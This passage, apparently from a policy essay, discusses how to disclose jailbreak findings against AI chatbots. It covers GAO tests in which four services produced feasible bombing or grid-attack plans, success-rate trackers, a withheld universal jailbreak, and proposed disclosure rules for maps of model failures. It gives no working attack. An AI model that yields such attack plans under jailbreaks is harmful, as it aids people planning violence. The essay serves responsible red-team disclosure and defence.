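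The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, made the opposite choice. It named the four services it tested but labeled their results Platform A to Platform D. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO tested the services covertly in spring 2026 and got a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each in under 12 hours. The labels give attackers no help in choosing a service for a given purpose, but they also spare each company from answering for its own result. Because all four services failed, the labels conceal less than they would have in FAR.AI's test, where two models did not fail.

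Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also publishes results by model and keeps its test questions private, in this case to keep them out of training data. In November 2026 it reported that a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The tests differ too much from FAR.AI's to show whether Google has closed the gap.

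Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said publicly that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic responded by crediting its investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

Shah has a point, since the team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of detailed requests about weapons is hard to dismiss as minor without evidence that the answers were wrong. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for developers including OpenAI, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*. This work gives it expertise and access, but also a business relationship with a company whose model did best.

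### Announcing a jailbreak without releasing it

An individual tester may publish far less than FAR.AI did. In July 2026, the tester known as Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method for a disclosure period. It is unclear whether a developer confirmed or fixed the jailbreak.

An announcement like this puts pressure on the developer and establishes who found the flaw first, while telling attackers little more than that a search could succeed. But outsiders can't check the claim, and if the method is never published, they can't tell whether the developer asked for more time, the tester signed a confidentiality agreement, or the jailbreak was weaker than advertised. FAR.AI's report describes its requests, judges and error rates, so readers can find faults in the work without seeing a complete attack. A tester working alone could get some of this benefit by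 having an independent organization confirm the result privately and publish a success rate.

### A disclosure rule for a whole map

Under all these arrangements, a flaw counts as a single problem that a developer either has or hasn't fixed. A behavioral sensitivity map may list hundreds of failures that have different causes and occur in several companies' models, so a rule for maps would have to settle several questions that don't arise for a single flaw.

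Disclosure may be hardest when the developer has repaired only some of the failures on a map. Suppose a map has 100 cells, 40 of them failing, and the developer repairs 35. If the researcher published the 95 safe cells and left the other five blank, the blanks would show attackers exactly where to look. Blanking out 15 safe cells as well would lower the chance that a randomly chosen blank cell contains a live failure from 100% to 25%, but an attacker with no map would have only a 5% chance of finding one in a random cell. It would be safer to publish only averages over large areas until the developer has repaired the remaining failures.

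The rule would also need a test for whether a flaw has been repaired. If the test is a new search, as suggested earlier, the researcher and developer could agree in advance on the number of tries and the highest success rate allowed for each failing area. Someone other than the developer should run the search.

A single deadline is unlikely to suit every map. Anthropic had a classifier within three weeks for the technique in the Fable 5 report, but Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested took more than a year of work on several layers of defense. The few months traditionally allowed in software would be more than enough for one technique but too short for a map showing that a model's safeguards are weak in general. The rule could set a short deadline for blocking the worst areas and a longer one for publishing the full map. Both deadlines have to be firm, or a developer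 could delay publication forever by leaving one area unrepaired.

The rule must also specify who receives the map. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates across both vulnerable models and all five subjects, while others worked only for some combinations of model and subject. If a researcher publishes a map of one model as soon as its developer has repaired it, the broad techniques may still work on a rival's model whose developer never saw the map. Testing the strongest entries on other leading models first would show which developers to warn. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC or the proposed clearinghouse, would then need to set one publication date for all of them. It would also have to protect the unpublished map, since a collection of unrepaired failures is an obvious target for theft.

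Maps also go out of date, so the rule should tie each map to a specific model version and require a retest if the developer releases a new one before publication. Gemini's lapse on harmful persuasion shows how a map that was safe to publish after one version could become useful to attackers again with the next.

For an open-weight model, the decision to publish a sensitivity map would have to depend less on a deadline than on how much harm the model could do without its safeguards and how easily an attacker could recreate the map. Companies that run the model in their products would still need time to add filters before the researcher publishes the map.
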